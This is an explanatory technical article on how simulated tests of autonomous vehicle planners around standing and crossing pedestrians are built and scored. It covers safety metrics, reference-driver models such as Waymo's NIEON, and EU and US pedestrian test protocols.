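# Testing autonomous vehicle planners around pedestrians: what simulated trajectory tests show and what deployment requires

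## What a planner does around pedestrians and what a simulated test checks

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, using hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS). According to FAME's *Automated driving system* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, the term covers only systems that perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). An ODD is the set of conditions the designers built the system for, such as roads, speeds, weather and light. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the abstract of the international standard for specifying an ODD, includes both static and dynamic attributes, so an ODD covers a street's traffic as well as its layout. A system built for dry city streets at up to 50 km/h may work very well there but be useless on a snowy motorway, and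 its test results from those streets do not apply to the motorway.

Pedestrians are among the hardest things for an autonomous car to handle. They don't keep to lanes, they can start or stop within a step, and a collision that only dents the car can kill them. Before an automated driving system (ADS) drives near pedestrians, developers test it in simulated encounters with people who are standing at the kerb, who may step out, or who are already crossing. Much of this testing concerns the planner, the component that chooses the car's future path and speed.

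In the classic design, the planner is the third of four components. Perception turns camera images and laser-scanner (lidar) returns into a list of objects, for example a person 25 m ahead, standing 1 m from the kerb. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner produces a planned trajectory, a timed sequence of future positions and speeds, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS, has this modular design. Its components exchange messages, and the testing tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reads the planner's decisions directly from these messages.

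A tester can also leave perception out and give the planner a perfect object list. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a study of planning around hidden road users, assumes in its simulations that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. This is a fair way to isolate the planner, but a pass does not rule out failures caused by perception errors.

### One planning cycle at a crosswalk

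Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk while a person on the pavement walks towards the same crosswalk. *Real-Time Constrained Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control for Proactive Autonomous Driving* (Batkovic, Zanon and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner for this situation in enough detail that we can follow it through one cycle.

The prediction component has a simple map of the pavements and crosswalks. Where a pedestrian could either stay on the pavement or cross the road, it predicts both paths. For each future moment, it gives a likely position and an ellipse around it that represents the uncertainty. The planner treats the area inside that ellipse as off limits to the car at that moment.

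This prohibition is a constraint, a condition the trajectory must meet. The car's limits are also constraints. Here, the planner may brake at no more than 2 m/s² and accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². Among the trajectories that meet the constraints, the planner looks for the one with the lowest cost, a number that rises with sideways distance from the intended path, departure from the desired speed, and large steering or acceleration commands. Collision avoidance is a constraint, while comfort is mostly part of the cost. This distinction matters when a test produces a bad drive, because a missing constraint and a badly weighted cost need different fixes.

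Batkovic and colleagues solve for the best trajectory directly. Other planners generate candidates and choose among them. The planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) samples random control sequences around a reference, calculates where each would take the vehicle, discards those with a predicted safety violation and ranks the rest by cost.

Batkovic and colleagues' planner selects a trajectory covering the next 5 s in 100 steps of 0.05 s. The car carries out only the first step before the planner takes new measurements and plans again, 20 times a second. The team tested this in a Volvo SUV on a test track near Gothenburg, using a simulated pedestrian for safety. As the car approached a left turn at 5 m/s, one of the pedestrian's predicted routes crossed its path, and the car slowed to let the pedestrian through. Each cycle took 10.3 ms on average and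 19.7 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms available.

Because of this constant replanning, the car almost never drives a planned trajectory to its end. A plan that would hit somebody in 4 s may do no harm if the next few plans correct it. It is more worrying when each plan looks safe by itself but delays braking a little longer, until no room to brake remains. Batkovic and colleagues could not guarantee that a workable plan in one cycle would leave a workable plan in the next, and named this as future work. They also assumed that a separate emergency layer would step in when something unexpected happened. Testing the gentle planner alone and testing it with the emergency layer can give different results for the same encounter.

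### Systems without a separate planner

Many recent systems are end-to-end, meaning that a neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory. Such a system may have no separate planner that a tester could give a perfect object list, but the tester can still check the trajectory and the resulting drive. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks in streets they had rebuilt in 3D from recorded drives. Their simulator rendered camera and lidar data from the car's current position, and a simple vehicle model followed the path that the network returned.

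The drawback is that perception errors and planning errors become hard to tell apart. A collision may come from a poor decision, a missed pedestrian, or a flaw in the rendering. UniAD, one of the four networks, detected 69% of the pedestrians the team inserted into the scenes. Li and colleagues partly address this problem by marking each simulation step as trusted or untrusted, based on how far the car has strayed from the recorded route. When traffic reacted to the car, 64% of the tested car's at-fault collisions occurred in trusted steps, and the team attributes only those to the network.

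### Why a crossing person and a standing person are different problems

Both cases start from the same piece of physics. A car that brakes to a standstill covers a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the reaction time (from the moment the person moves to the moment the brakes take hold) and a the deceleration. A reaction time of 0.5 s gives these distances:

| Speed | Hard braking (7 m/s²) | Gentle braking (2.5 m/s²) |
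|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 18.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 45.5 m |

Going from 30 to 50 km/h more than doubles the stopping distance, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. How hard the car brakes matters about as much. At the 2 m/s² limit of Batkovic and colleagues, a car doing 50 km/h would need 55 m to stop. A planner restricted to comfortable stops has to start braking while the pedestrian is still far away, and predictions that far ahead are unreliable.

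When someone is already crossing, the planner can predict roughly where they will go, and the problem is timing. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person takes 2.1 s to cross a lane 3 m wide. The car has to arrive before they enter the lane or after they leave it. If a car 80 m away at 10 m/s would arrive when the person is halfway across the lane, slowing to 8 m/s delays its arrival from 8 s to 10 s, and it doesn't need to stop.

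Benciolini, Brüdigam and Leibold (2021), in *Multistage Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Urban Automated Driving*, built a planner with two layers. The lower layer plans the trajectory 2 s ahead, and the upper layer sets the speed by looking 16 s ahead. In their simulated crossing, the car using only the lower layer held its cruising speed, then braked hard and waited. With the upper layer added, it slowed early and passed behind the pedestrian without stopping. The lower layer keeps the car out of an area that has a chosen probability of containing the pedestrian, 90% in that simulation. Each plan therefore accepts some risk so that the car can drive less timidly.

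Zhang (2024), in *DP and QP Based Decision-making and Planning for Autonomous Vehicle*, draws the timing problem as a graph of distance along the path against time. A crossing pedestrian blocks part of the graph, and the planner must find a line that avoids it. In Zhang's simulation, the pedestrian walks clear of the car's path and stops, so the obstacle disappears from the graph and the car accelerates.

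That is the right response to someone who has finished crossing, but it would be dangerous with someone who has stopped at the kerb and is about to cross. A snapshot of position and speed may look the same for both. The planner has to choose whether to wait, pass slowly or pass at speed without knowing whether the person will move. A car that waited for everyone standing near a road would hardly get through a city. At 50 km/h, a car less than about 21 m from the person cannot stop in time if they step into its path, even with hard braking. A slower car can still stop when it is closer. By the formula, a car 5 m away can stop with hard braking if it is doing no more than 20 km/h.

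In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026) give the planner a trajectory that branches after the first second, with one branch for the case in which the person crosses and another for the case in which they stay. The planner weights the costs, but not the constraints, by the probability of a crossing. An unlikely crossing therefore has only a small effect on how briskly the car drives, but however unlikely it is, the shared first second must leave room to stop 2.5 m short of the person, with braking of up to 8 m/s².

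The simulated drives each lasted half an hour and passed 20 pedestrians per kilometre, 5% of whom crossed. The car averaged 10.7 m/s with the forked trajectory, 7.8 m/s with a planner that prepared to stop for everyone whose intention was unclear, and 12.6 m/s with a planner given advance information about who would cross. The forked trajectory therefore recovered about 60% of the speed lost to uncertainty. When 25% of pedestrians crossed, all three were slower and the differences between them were smaller.

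The simulation was easier than a real street in two ways. Every simulated pedestrian eventually crossed or walked on, whereas a real one may just stand there. The car's behavior also had no effect on whether simulated pedestrians crossed. In experiments that *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews, pedestrians often took a low approach speed as a sign that the car was yielding, so a car that slows down to find out whether someone will cross may prompt them to cross. Steady driving may have the opposite effect. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) covers nine recorded cases of people hesitating in front of turning automated cars, and in several of them the lack of visible braking may have looked like a refusal to give way.

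### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recording of a real drive and proposes a trajectory at each moment. A program scores the proposals, often by their distance from what the recorded driver did. The proposals do not change what happens next, so the test cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Suppose the recorded driver braked in good time for a pedestrian. A planner that tends to brake a second late receives, at every moment, data from a car that is already slowing, so its lateness never has consequences. In closed-loop simulation, the planner controls the car, and each new observation depends on where the car has gone.

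How much this matters in practice depends partly on which score is used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods with published results on both kinds of benchmark. The overall open-loop score ranked the methods much as the closed-loop score did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The open-loop collision measure, the part closest to a pedestrian test, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. Both figures are rough because they come from only eight methods.

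*ContinualDrive* (2026) reports evidence closer to a real release decision. It applied two approval rules based on open-loop error to 12 retrained versions of a planner called PlanTF. Each rule approved six, and seven versions passed at least one rule. All seven scored below the original in closed loop, three of them by a statistically detectable margin. A developer who relied on either rule would have released a planner that had a better open-loop score but scored lower in closed loop.

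Closed-loop tests can also mislead, because in some simulators, including *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely while other road users replay their recorded movements regardless of what it does. Li and colleagues compared replayed vehicles with reactive ones in 656 pairs of runs and found that collisions for which the tested car was not at fault fell from 195 with replay to 9 with reactive vehicles. Almost all of those under replay were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded vehicle drove into a tested car that had departed from the recording. A replayed pedestrian doesn't react either, and will walk into the side of a car stopped in its path. How a simulated person should react is a separate modelling problem.

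### What a pass can support

Testers describe an encounter at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity in it. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, and a simulator can run only this kind. In Li and colleagues' crossing tests, a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s enters the car's lane when the car is between 0.5 and 6 s away. That range is part of a logical scenario. The team took nine values from it, and each value on a particular street gives a concrete scenario.

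Three of the four networks hit the pedestrian, or a cyclist in the matching test, only at the two shortest margins. The fourth, VAD, hit half of the pedestrians and cyclists at 2 s and some at 4 s. At 0.5 s, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 s reaches the crossing point before its brakes take effect, so a collision is weak evidence against any planner. VAD's collisions at 4 s are hard to attribute to a lack of braking time.

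A developer might use a pass to support any of three claims, which require very different evidence. The most modest is that the planner passed on this street, at this speed, with this simulated person and the tester's chosen near-miss threshold. One closed-loop run is enough to support it. Zhang's study is limited to this kind of claim. It uses a single crossing pedestrian and explicitly states that the tests leave out yielding and traffic safety.

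A claim that the planner passes cases like this one covers the whole logical scenario, so it needs runs spread across the parameter ranges. Passing at the tightest margin does not show that the planner will pass at longer ones. Li and colleagues found that outcomes did not improve steadily as the margin grew, because a person stays in the lane for several seconds and a longer margin can bring the car to the crossing while they are still there. Their pedestrian tests used nine margins on two to four streets per network, which is few for a claim of this kind.

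A claim that the ADS is safe on the road covers the whole ODD. Supporting it requires evidence about how often each kind of encounter happens there, whether perception detects pedestrians, how the brakes and tyres perform, and how much the simulator differs from real streets. Planner-only tests provide none of this evidence, no matter how many the planner passes. Even for comparing research systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats strong scores on different benchmarks as "different claims" and recommends at least one test on real recordings alongside one in reactive closed-loop simulation.

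A pending UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to show that their design is sound and that the car obeys traffic rules, UN News (2026) reported. They would have to provide results from test tracks and real-world trials along with simulator results. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

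## Setting the pass criteria for a planned trajectory

Simulated tests need a definition of a pass, and existing rules provide only part of one. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, sort the requirements in a UN regulation on automated driving by how directly a tester can score them. Specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, give a number to check each run against. A general requirement is that the car cause no collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the manufacturer has to work out which collisions those are. Soft requirements, such as driving steadily enough not to confuse other road users, have no number. Most of what people mean by driving safely around pedestrians is general or soft, so developers have to supply the numbers themselves.

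### Five measurements of one crossing

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with its front bumper 20 m from the path of a person walking across the road. The car will sweep a strip 2.1 m wide. The person, treated as a point, walks at 1.4 m/s, enters the strip after 1.0 s and leaves it after 2.5 s. At constant speed, the car would reach the person's path after 2.0 s and hit them. Instead, its brakes take effect at 0.5 s, 15 m from the path, and slow it at 4 m/s². When the person leaves the strip, the car is 3 m from the path and moving at 2 m/s, and it continues at that speed.

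| Measure | Definition | In this encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | Time until contact if both keep their present motion | 2.0 s at first, 1.2 s at its lowest |
| Required deceleration | Constant braking that would stop the car just short of the person's line, v² / (2d) | 2.5 m/s² at first, 3.3 m/s² when the brakes take hold |
| Minimum distance | Smallest gap between car and person | 1.7 m |
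| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time between the person leaving the strip and the car reaching their line | 1.5 s |
| Impact speed | Speed at contact, √(v² − 2ad) after braking at a over distance d | No contact |

If the brakes had taken hold half a second later, the car would have had 10 m left. Braking at the same 4 m/s², it would have hit the person at √(100 − 80) = 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h, about a tenth of a second before they were out of the way.

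These measures can give opposite results. If the same car starts 28 m away and holds its speed of 36 km/h, it reaches the person's line after 2.8 s and passes 0.4 m behind them. The two are never on course to collide, so TTC is undefined throughout and the required deceleration is zero. The run would pass a criterion based on either measure, yet PET is 0.3 s, which most people would call a near miss. PET can also make a dangerous run look safe. If a car brakes violently, stops a hand's width short of the person and waits, it crosses their line much later, so PET is long. A tester therefore needs at least one measure based on predicted motion and one based on what happened.

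The same problem occurs in studies of human driving. In *Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors* (2023), a roundabout study, peak required deceleration was higher at the highest level of aggressive driving than at the medium level, but TTC did not differ significantly between the two.

Testers also need to check that the numbers are possible. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,024 simulated encounters, 127 of which ended in a collision. For a pedestrian who crosses suddenly, their summary lists one collision, a minimum distance of 30 m, a minimum TTC of 4.26 s and a risk level of "Low". They explain the rating by early braking and a mild impact, but a run that ended in contact can't have had that minimum distance or TTC. A simple automatic check that every collision has a minimum distance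 of zero would catch this.

### From impact speed to expected injury

An injury-risk curve converts impact speed into a probability of injury. Researchers fit the curve to investigated crashes, often using an S-shaped function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁v))

Here v is the impact speed, and b₀ and b₁ are estimated from the crash data. The injury level is usually MAIS3+, meaning the person's worst injury is at least "serious" on a standard medical scale.

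With b₀ = −5 and b₁ = 0.1 per km/h, values invented for easy arithmetic, the risk is 3% at 16 km/h, 12% at 30 km/h and 50% at 50 km/h. Adding up the risks over a set of runs gives the expected number of serious injuries. On this curve, one collision at 40 km/h (27%) is worse than five at 20 km/h (24% altogether), although a plain collision count would rank the five as worse. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, adds risks in this way and compares the total with that of the real fatal crashes it reconstructed.

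A threshold is simpler. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, count a collision as a serious injury event when the risk reaches 10% for an adult pedestrian or 1.5% for a child. The child's threshold is lower because their curves don't account for age and a child is more likely to be hit by the lower part of the vehicle. On the invented curve, these thresholds fall at 28 km/h and 8 km/h, so the 16 km/h impact from the late-braking run would count for a child but not for an adult. A threshold also treats impacts with risks of 1% and 9% the same for an adult. Kusano and colleagues partly make up for this by keeping a separate count of all collisions.

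### Properties that a program can check over time

A rule such as "the distance always exceeds 2.5 m" concerns a whole run, not one moment. Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. It adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary conditions, and a program can check the result against a recorded run. It can also calculate a robustness value, the margin by which the run met or broke the rule. For this rule the robustness is

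ρ = the smallest value of (distance − 2.5 m) during the run

In the encounter above, the car that rolled on came within 1.7 m of the person, so its robustness is −0.8 m and it fails. If it had kept braking to a standstill, it would have stopped 2.5 m short of the person's line. The person would have moved on a little by then, so the closest distance would be 2.58 m and the robustness +0.08 m. The car would narrowly pass, but slightly worn brakes might make it fail, so developers want the robustness value as well as the verdict. A search program can also use that value to move towards test parameters that make the planner fail.

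"Always" takes the smallest margin over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" takes the larger. "If A, then B" means "B, or not A". Suppose the rule lets the car come closer than 2.5 m as long as it is doing no more than 1.4 m/s. The car that rolled on missed the required distance by 0.8 m and exceeded the allowed speed by 0.6 m/s, so taking the larger margin means comparing metres with metres per second. The developer has to scale both first, for example by dividing each by the largest violation they would tolerate, and the choice of scale affects which runs look worst.

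A car can also pass a conditional rule without ever meeting its condition. For example, a car that stops 30 m from everyone never comes within 2.5 m of anyone, so the speed rule for that distance never applies. Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, so a car that falls below the limit for 0.05 seconds can get the same score as one that stays below it for three seconds.

### Which collisions should fail a planner

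The strictest standard is no collisions. It is easy to score, and it suits tests in which any reasonable planner has plenty of time to react. But if a person steps out 8 m in front of a car doing 10 m/s, no planner can stop in time, because the car needs 12.1 m with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s². If a test set has many such cases, the score depends mostly on how many unavoidable collisions the tester included.

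A second standard does not count physically unavoidable collisions as failures. The tester then has to decide the point from which to judge avoidability. The 8 m case is unavoidable at 10 m/s, but a car doing 5 m/s needs only 4.3 m to stop, so the result depends on whether the tester takes the car's speed as given. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for safe gaps and speeds, is one attempt to settle such questions in advance.

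The third standard compares the ADS with a reference driver, a model of what a good human driver would do. European type-approval rules use the phrase "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, careful can mean noticing risks in time, while competent means handling a critical situation well. The survey also warns that a driver who is too careful makes a poor reference. Researchers have not yet finished turning these terms into numbers. Op den Camp and de Gelder point to a method in which expert assessors rate people's driving, but its proof of concept covers only keeping distance on highways.

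### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo's NIEON model (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) represents a driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives like that all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The hard part is deciding when this driver reacts. Older models use a fixed reaction time, but Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, object that human response times depend on the situation and that many real conflicts offer no obvious moment to start the clock. In their model, the driver begins with an expectation, such as that the person at the kerb will stay there. Surprising evidence then builds up until the driver accepts the alternative, that the person is stepping out. Analysts mark the start and end of this surprising evidence,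 and the interval between them is the ramp-up time. The response time is a linear function of it:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Waymo fits the two constants, the intercept and the slope, to real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road. With illustrative values of 0.5 s and 0.6, a driver would respond in 0.68 s to a pedestrian who bolts into the road (ramp-up 0.3 s) and in 1.1 s to one who drifts off the kerb over one second. The main weakness is that people mark the timing of the surprise by hand, though they follow written procedures. Moving its start by a few tenths of a second could change the benchmark by as much as a real difference between drivers.

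If the pass criterion is a reference model with a fixed reaction time, a planner could brake later than human drivers and still pass. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of human timing in traffic, cites work in which such a model braked later than human drivers did in real near misses.

Once NIEON responds, its braking builds at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², values that Scanlon and colleagues took from human crashes and near-crashes. They also simulate the model braking while swerving left and right. In the crossing encounter above, a NIEON driver who took 1.0 s to respond would stop about 2.6 m short of the person's path. The planner that began braking at the same moment, but only at 4 m/s², hit the person at 16 km/h, so it would fail a comparison with this driver.

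Waymo uses NIEON in its collision avoidance testing. Kusano and colleagues include only scenarios in which someone else does something surprising and the car has to take urgent evasive action. They leave out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. Scenarios that NIEON always passes or always fails don't help distinguish good driving from bad, so Waymo limits how many it includes. It also varies NIEON's response time and checks that the failure rate in each group of scenarios changes by a statistically significant amount. If the change isn't significant, Waymo adds scenarios to that group.

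The ADS then has to match or beat NIEON on collisions and on serious injury events within each group of similar scenarios, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo uses a smaller intercept, which makes the reference driver react sooner and the test harder. The ADS doesn't have to do as well as NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON is given the best result of its three manoeuvres, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

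Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups for the start of driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix, and 48% of the scenarios were potential conflicts with a pedestrian or cyclist. The automated driving system met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the counts, so an outsider can't tell whether it passed comfortably or narrowly. They also don't weight the scenarios by how often each occurs on the road, so the result is not a crash rate.

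Scanlon and colleagues examined a much smaller set in more detail. They rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replaced a human driver with Waymo's ADS and found 16 cases in which the ADS needed urgent evasive action after someone else's surprising move. The ADS avoided 12 collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk across the 16 cases, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%. The whole difference came from intersection cases. Both avoided every collision in the pedestrian, cyclist and head-on cases, so this comparison provides little evidence of which is better around pedestrians.

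### Caution before the person appears

The NIEON reference driver starts at the speed the ADS had already chosen, so the comparison does not test whether that speed was appropriate. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead, an ADS travelling at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², hits the child at 27 km/h. A reference driver who starts at the same speed and brakes equally hard but takes 0.7 s to react hits the child at 33 km/h, so the ADS passes. At 6 m/s, the ADS would have stopped with more than 2 m to spare.

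The choice of human benchmark became a public argument after a Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported that the car hit the child at under 6 mph, and that Waymo's modelled human driver would have done so at about 14 mph. Koopman, a longtime researcher of self-driving car safety, argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that the proper comparison is with a careful driver who has already slowed down because of the surroundings. He considers a child emerging between double-parked cars during school drop-off an ordinary event that a driver should expect. He accepts that models like NIEON are useful but says they don't cover a failure to respond to a risky setting.

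Scanlon and colleagues had said much the same about their own method. They designed NIEON to isolate the response to a conflict, and they report separately how often the ADS avoided the conflict. Of 36 potentially avoidable collisions in which another road user made the surprising move, the ADS prevented 20 without any urgent manoeuvre. This is evidence of earlier caution, but it compares the ADS with the people in fatal crashes, some of whom were drunk or speeding, so it doesn't show how a careful driver would have approached the same street.

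Waymo's newer model is ReD, short for Reference Driver. While NIEON mainly models when a person would react, ReD also models how a driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses a manoeuvre. Waymo (2026) says ReD can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids entering the conflict.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that predicts how the next few seconds might go and keeps its current plan until enough surprise has accumulated. It then looks for a plan that better balances speed, lane position, gentle control, collision risk and safety margins. The approach is promising, but it was tested on three conflicts between cars, none involving a pedestrian. In the rear-end tests, the model's desired speed was set to its speed at the start of the run. To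 use the model to judge a car's speed past a school, testers would have to start it much earlier and decide what speed a careful driver would want there.

The objection still applies to NIEON. ReD could resolve it, but this hasn't yet been shown for pedestrians. Meanwhile, a tester can also record the car's speed when the pedestrian first becomes visible, and fail the run if the car couldn't have stopped in time from that point. This criterion needs no model of a human, but testers must decide which hidden pedestrians the planner should account for.

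### Criteria for people who are standing still

Stopped pedestrians need separate criteria. A person waiting at the kerb has no PET because they never cross, and usually no TTC because the car isn't heading for them. A minimum distance of 2.5 m is also a poor criterion, since on many streets a car can't stay that far from people on the pavement.

Scoring standing pedestrians together with crossing pedestrians can hide failures. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into recorded driving scenes and checks whether a neural network's trajectory changes enough to be safe. For a person standing in the lane 2 s ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, but 62% of its trajectories were still unsafe. The study's measure of safety improvement was less than half as large for Alpamayo 2, although the two models recognised the standing person at similar rates (56% and 60%). They performed about equally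 with crossing pedestrians, probably because the person may walk clear and mild braking is often enough. A combined score would have understated the large difference between the models when the pedestrian was standing.

For someone at the kerb, passing speed and clearance belong together. Suppose there is a clearance c between the person and the strip that the car will sweep, and the person steps out at speed u. They reach the strip after c/u seconds. If the car is very close, its front will already have passed them. If it is far enough away, it can stop. Between these distances it can do neither, and this dangerous zone disappears only if the car's speed is no more than

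v = 2a × (c/u − t)

where a is its deceleration and t its reaction time. With hard braking at 7 m/s², a reaction time of 0.5 s and a person who walks out at 1.4 m/s, the limit is 11 km/h at 1 m of clearance, 29 km/h at 1.5 m and 47 km/h at 2 m. Moving over by half a metre therefore buys the car a great deal of speed. For a child who runs out at 3 m/s, the limit is only 8 km/h at 2 m, and at 1.5 m no speed is low enough. The formula doesn't cover someone who walks into the side of the car. It also shows why a developer can't assume a running child at every kerb, and why assuming an adult outside a school would be reckless.

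Where the law gives the pedestrian priority, a trajectory that passes slowly should still fail. Traffic laws differ on whether a driver must yield to someone waiting at a crosswalk or only to someone who has stepped onto it, so testers have to label each scenario according to the law where the car will drive. They can then write the rule as a temporal property: if the person has priority and the car can stop comfortably, the car doesn't enter the crosswalk until the person has crossed or given up the crossing. Stopping comfortably from 50 km/h takes about 45 m, so a person who turns towards the crosswalk when the car is 20 m away requires a different rule.

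The car must also move again at some point. Some people stand at a crosswalk to finish a phone call, and simulations in which everyone eventually moves, like Phiquepal and Toussaint's, can't show whether a planner would wait forever. A tester can require the car to start passing at walking pace within, say, 10 s if the person hasn't moved and nothing obliges it to keep yielding. If the law still requires the car to yield, that conflicts with the requirement to move again, and the developer has to specify which takes priority or whether the car should ask a remote operator for help.

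### Exposing needless braking

A planner that stops for every person within sight will have long TTCs, excellent robustness values and no simulated collisions. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, argue that scenario testing concentrates on collision avoidance and lacks a complete way to judge good driving. Waymo's collision avoidance testing could miss excessive caution because it covers only scenarios that call for evasive action, and none in which the planner should drive on. Its collision count also leaves out impacts confined to the rear of the car, and the method doesn't estimate later crashes that a sudden stop might cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes for a dog and was hit from behind, possibly because it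 had braked suddenly.

The most direct remedy is to run scenarios in pairs. Both runs are identical until the person at the kerb steps out in one and stays put in the other. The tester counts collisions in the first set of runs and unnecessary stops in the second, so a planner that always stops fails the second set.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) applies a similar idea to real recordings. Researchers moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a van driven by a safety operator. The tested model had to choose between the operator's actual trajectory and an alternative at two moments, one before the crossing and one while the operator was braking. Choosing the alternative meant braking for no reason at the first moment and failing to stop for the dummy at the second.

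Progress measures show how much time a planner loses by being too cautious. Suppose a car doing 10 m/s brakes to a stop at 2 m/s² for someone who never crosses, waits 3 s and accelerates back to 10 m/s at 1 m/s². It takes 18 s to cover 75 m, which would have taken 7.5 s at constant speed. Five such stops in a kilometre add more than 50 s to a 100 s drive. Average speed can hide this delay, because a planner may make up the time by driving too fast where there are no pedestrians. Time lost per pedestrian who didn't cross is a better measure.

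Comfort measures include peak deceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A correct response can score badly on these measures alone, since a planner should brake hard when a child runs out. It helps to compare the braking the car used with the braking it needed. In the crossing encounter, the car braked at 4 m/s² when 3.3 m/s² would have been enough to stop short of the person's line. Braking at 8 m/s² there would have been needlessly rough, but it would have been appropriate if the person had stepped out closer to the car.

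A release can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Kusano and colleagues describe an ADS version that had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian crossings. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The change also altered when NIEON began its evasive maneuver, and measured against NIEON, the new version had only one extra collision. Waymo judged the new behavior more conservative and, since the version still met the criteria, made no further changes to its testing.

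## Choosing the stopped and crossing pedestrian scenarios

Even well-chosen pass criteria can't catch a failure that no scenario triggers. If no test includes a running pedestrian, a planner that brakes too late for running children can pass them all. The results won't show that the scenario is missing, so the gap is easy to miss.

No single source of scenarios is enough. Developers can draw on official test protocols, crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic, and hazard analysis, in which experts systematically work out what could go wrong.

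### The official pedestrian tests

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets tests for a whole ADS. The US standard known as FMVSS 127, reproduced in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers only automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, also tests emergency braking and not a whole ADS. The main pedestrian cases in the two legal texts are:

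| Case | Car speed (km/h) | Pedestrian | Light | View | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, crossing | Up to 60 | Up to 5 km/h | Varies within the ODD | Clear | No collision |
| EU, crossing | Not fixed | Speed not fixed | Varies within the ODD | Obstructed | Impact speed cut by at least 20 km/h |
| EU, standing in the lane | Up to the ADS's maximum | Still | Varies within the ODD | Clear, or blocked until the car ahead changes lane | No collision |
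| EU, walking along the lane | Up to the ADS's maximum | Up to 5 km/h | Varies within the ODD | Clear | No collision |
| US, crossing from the right | 10–60 | Adult, 5 km/h | Day and dark | Clear | No contact |
| US, crossing from the left | 10–60 | Adult, 8 km/h | Day | Clear | No contact |
| US, crossing from the right | 10–50 | Child, 5 km/h | Day | Blocked by two parked cars | No contact |
| US, standing in the lane | 10–55 | Adult, still | Day and dark | Clear | No contact |
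| US, walking along the lane | 10–65 | Adult, 5 km/h | Day and dark | Clear | No contact |

Both texts have changed since they first appeared. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept the pedestrian speeds but added tests for automated valet parking, in which the car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision in its direction of travel. Several of these tests use the smallest person the system can detect, a size the manufacturer specifies, so the results alone don't show whether the system would miss a toddler.

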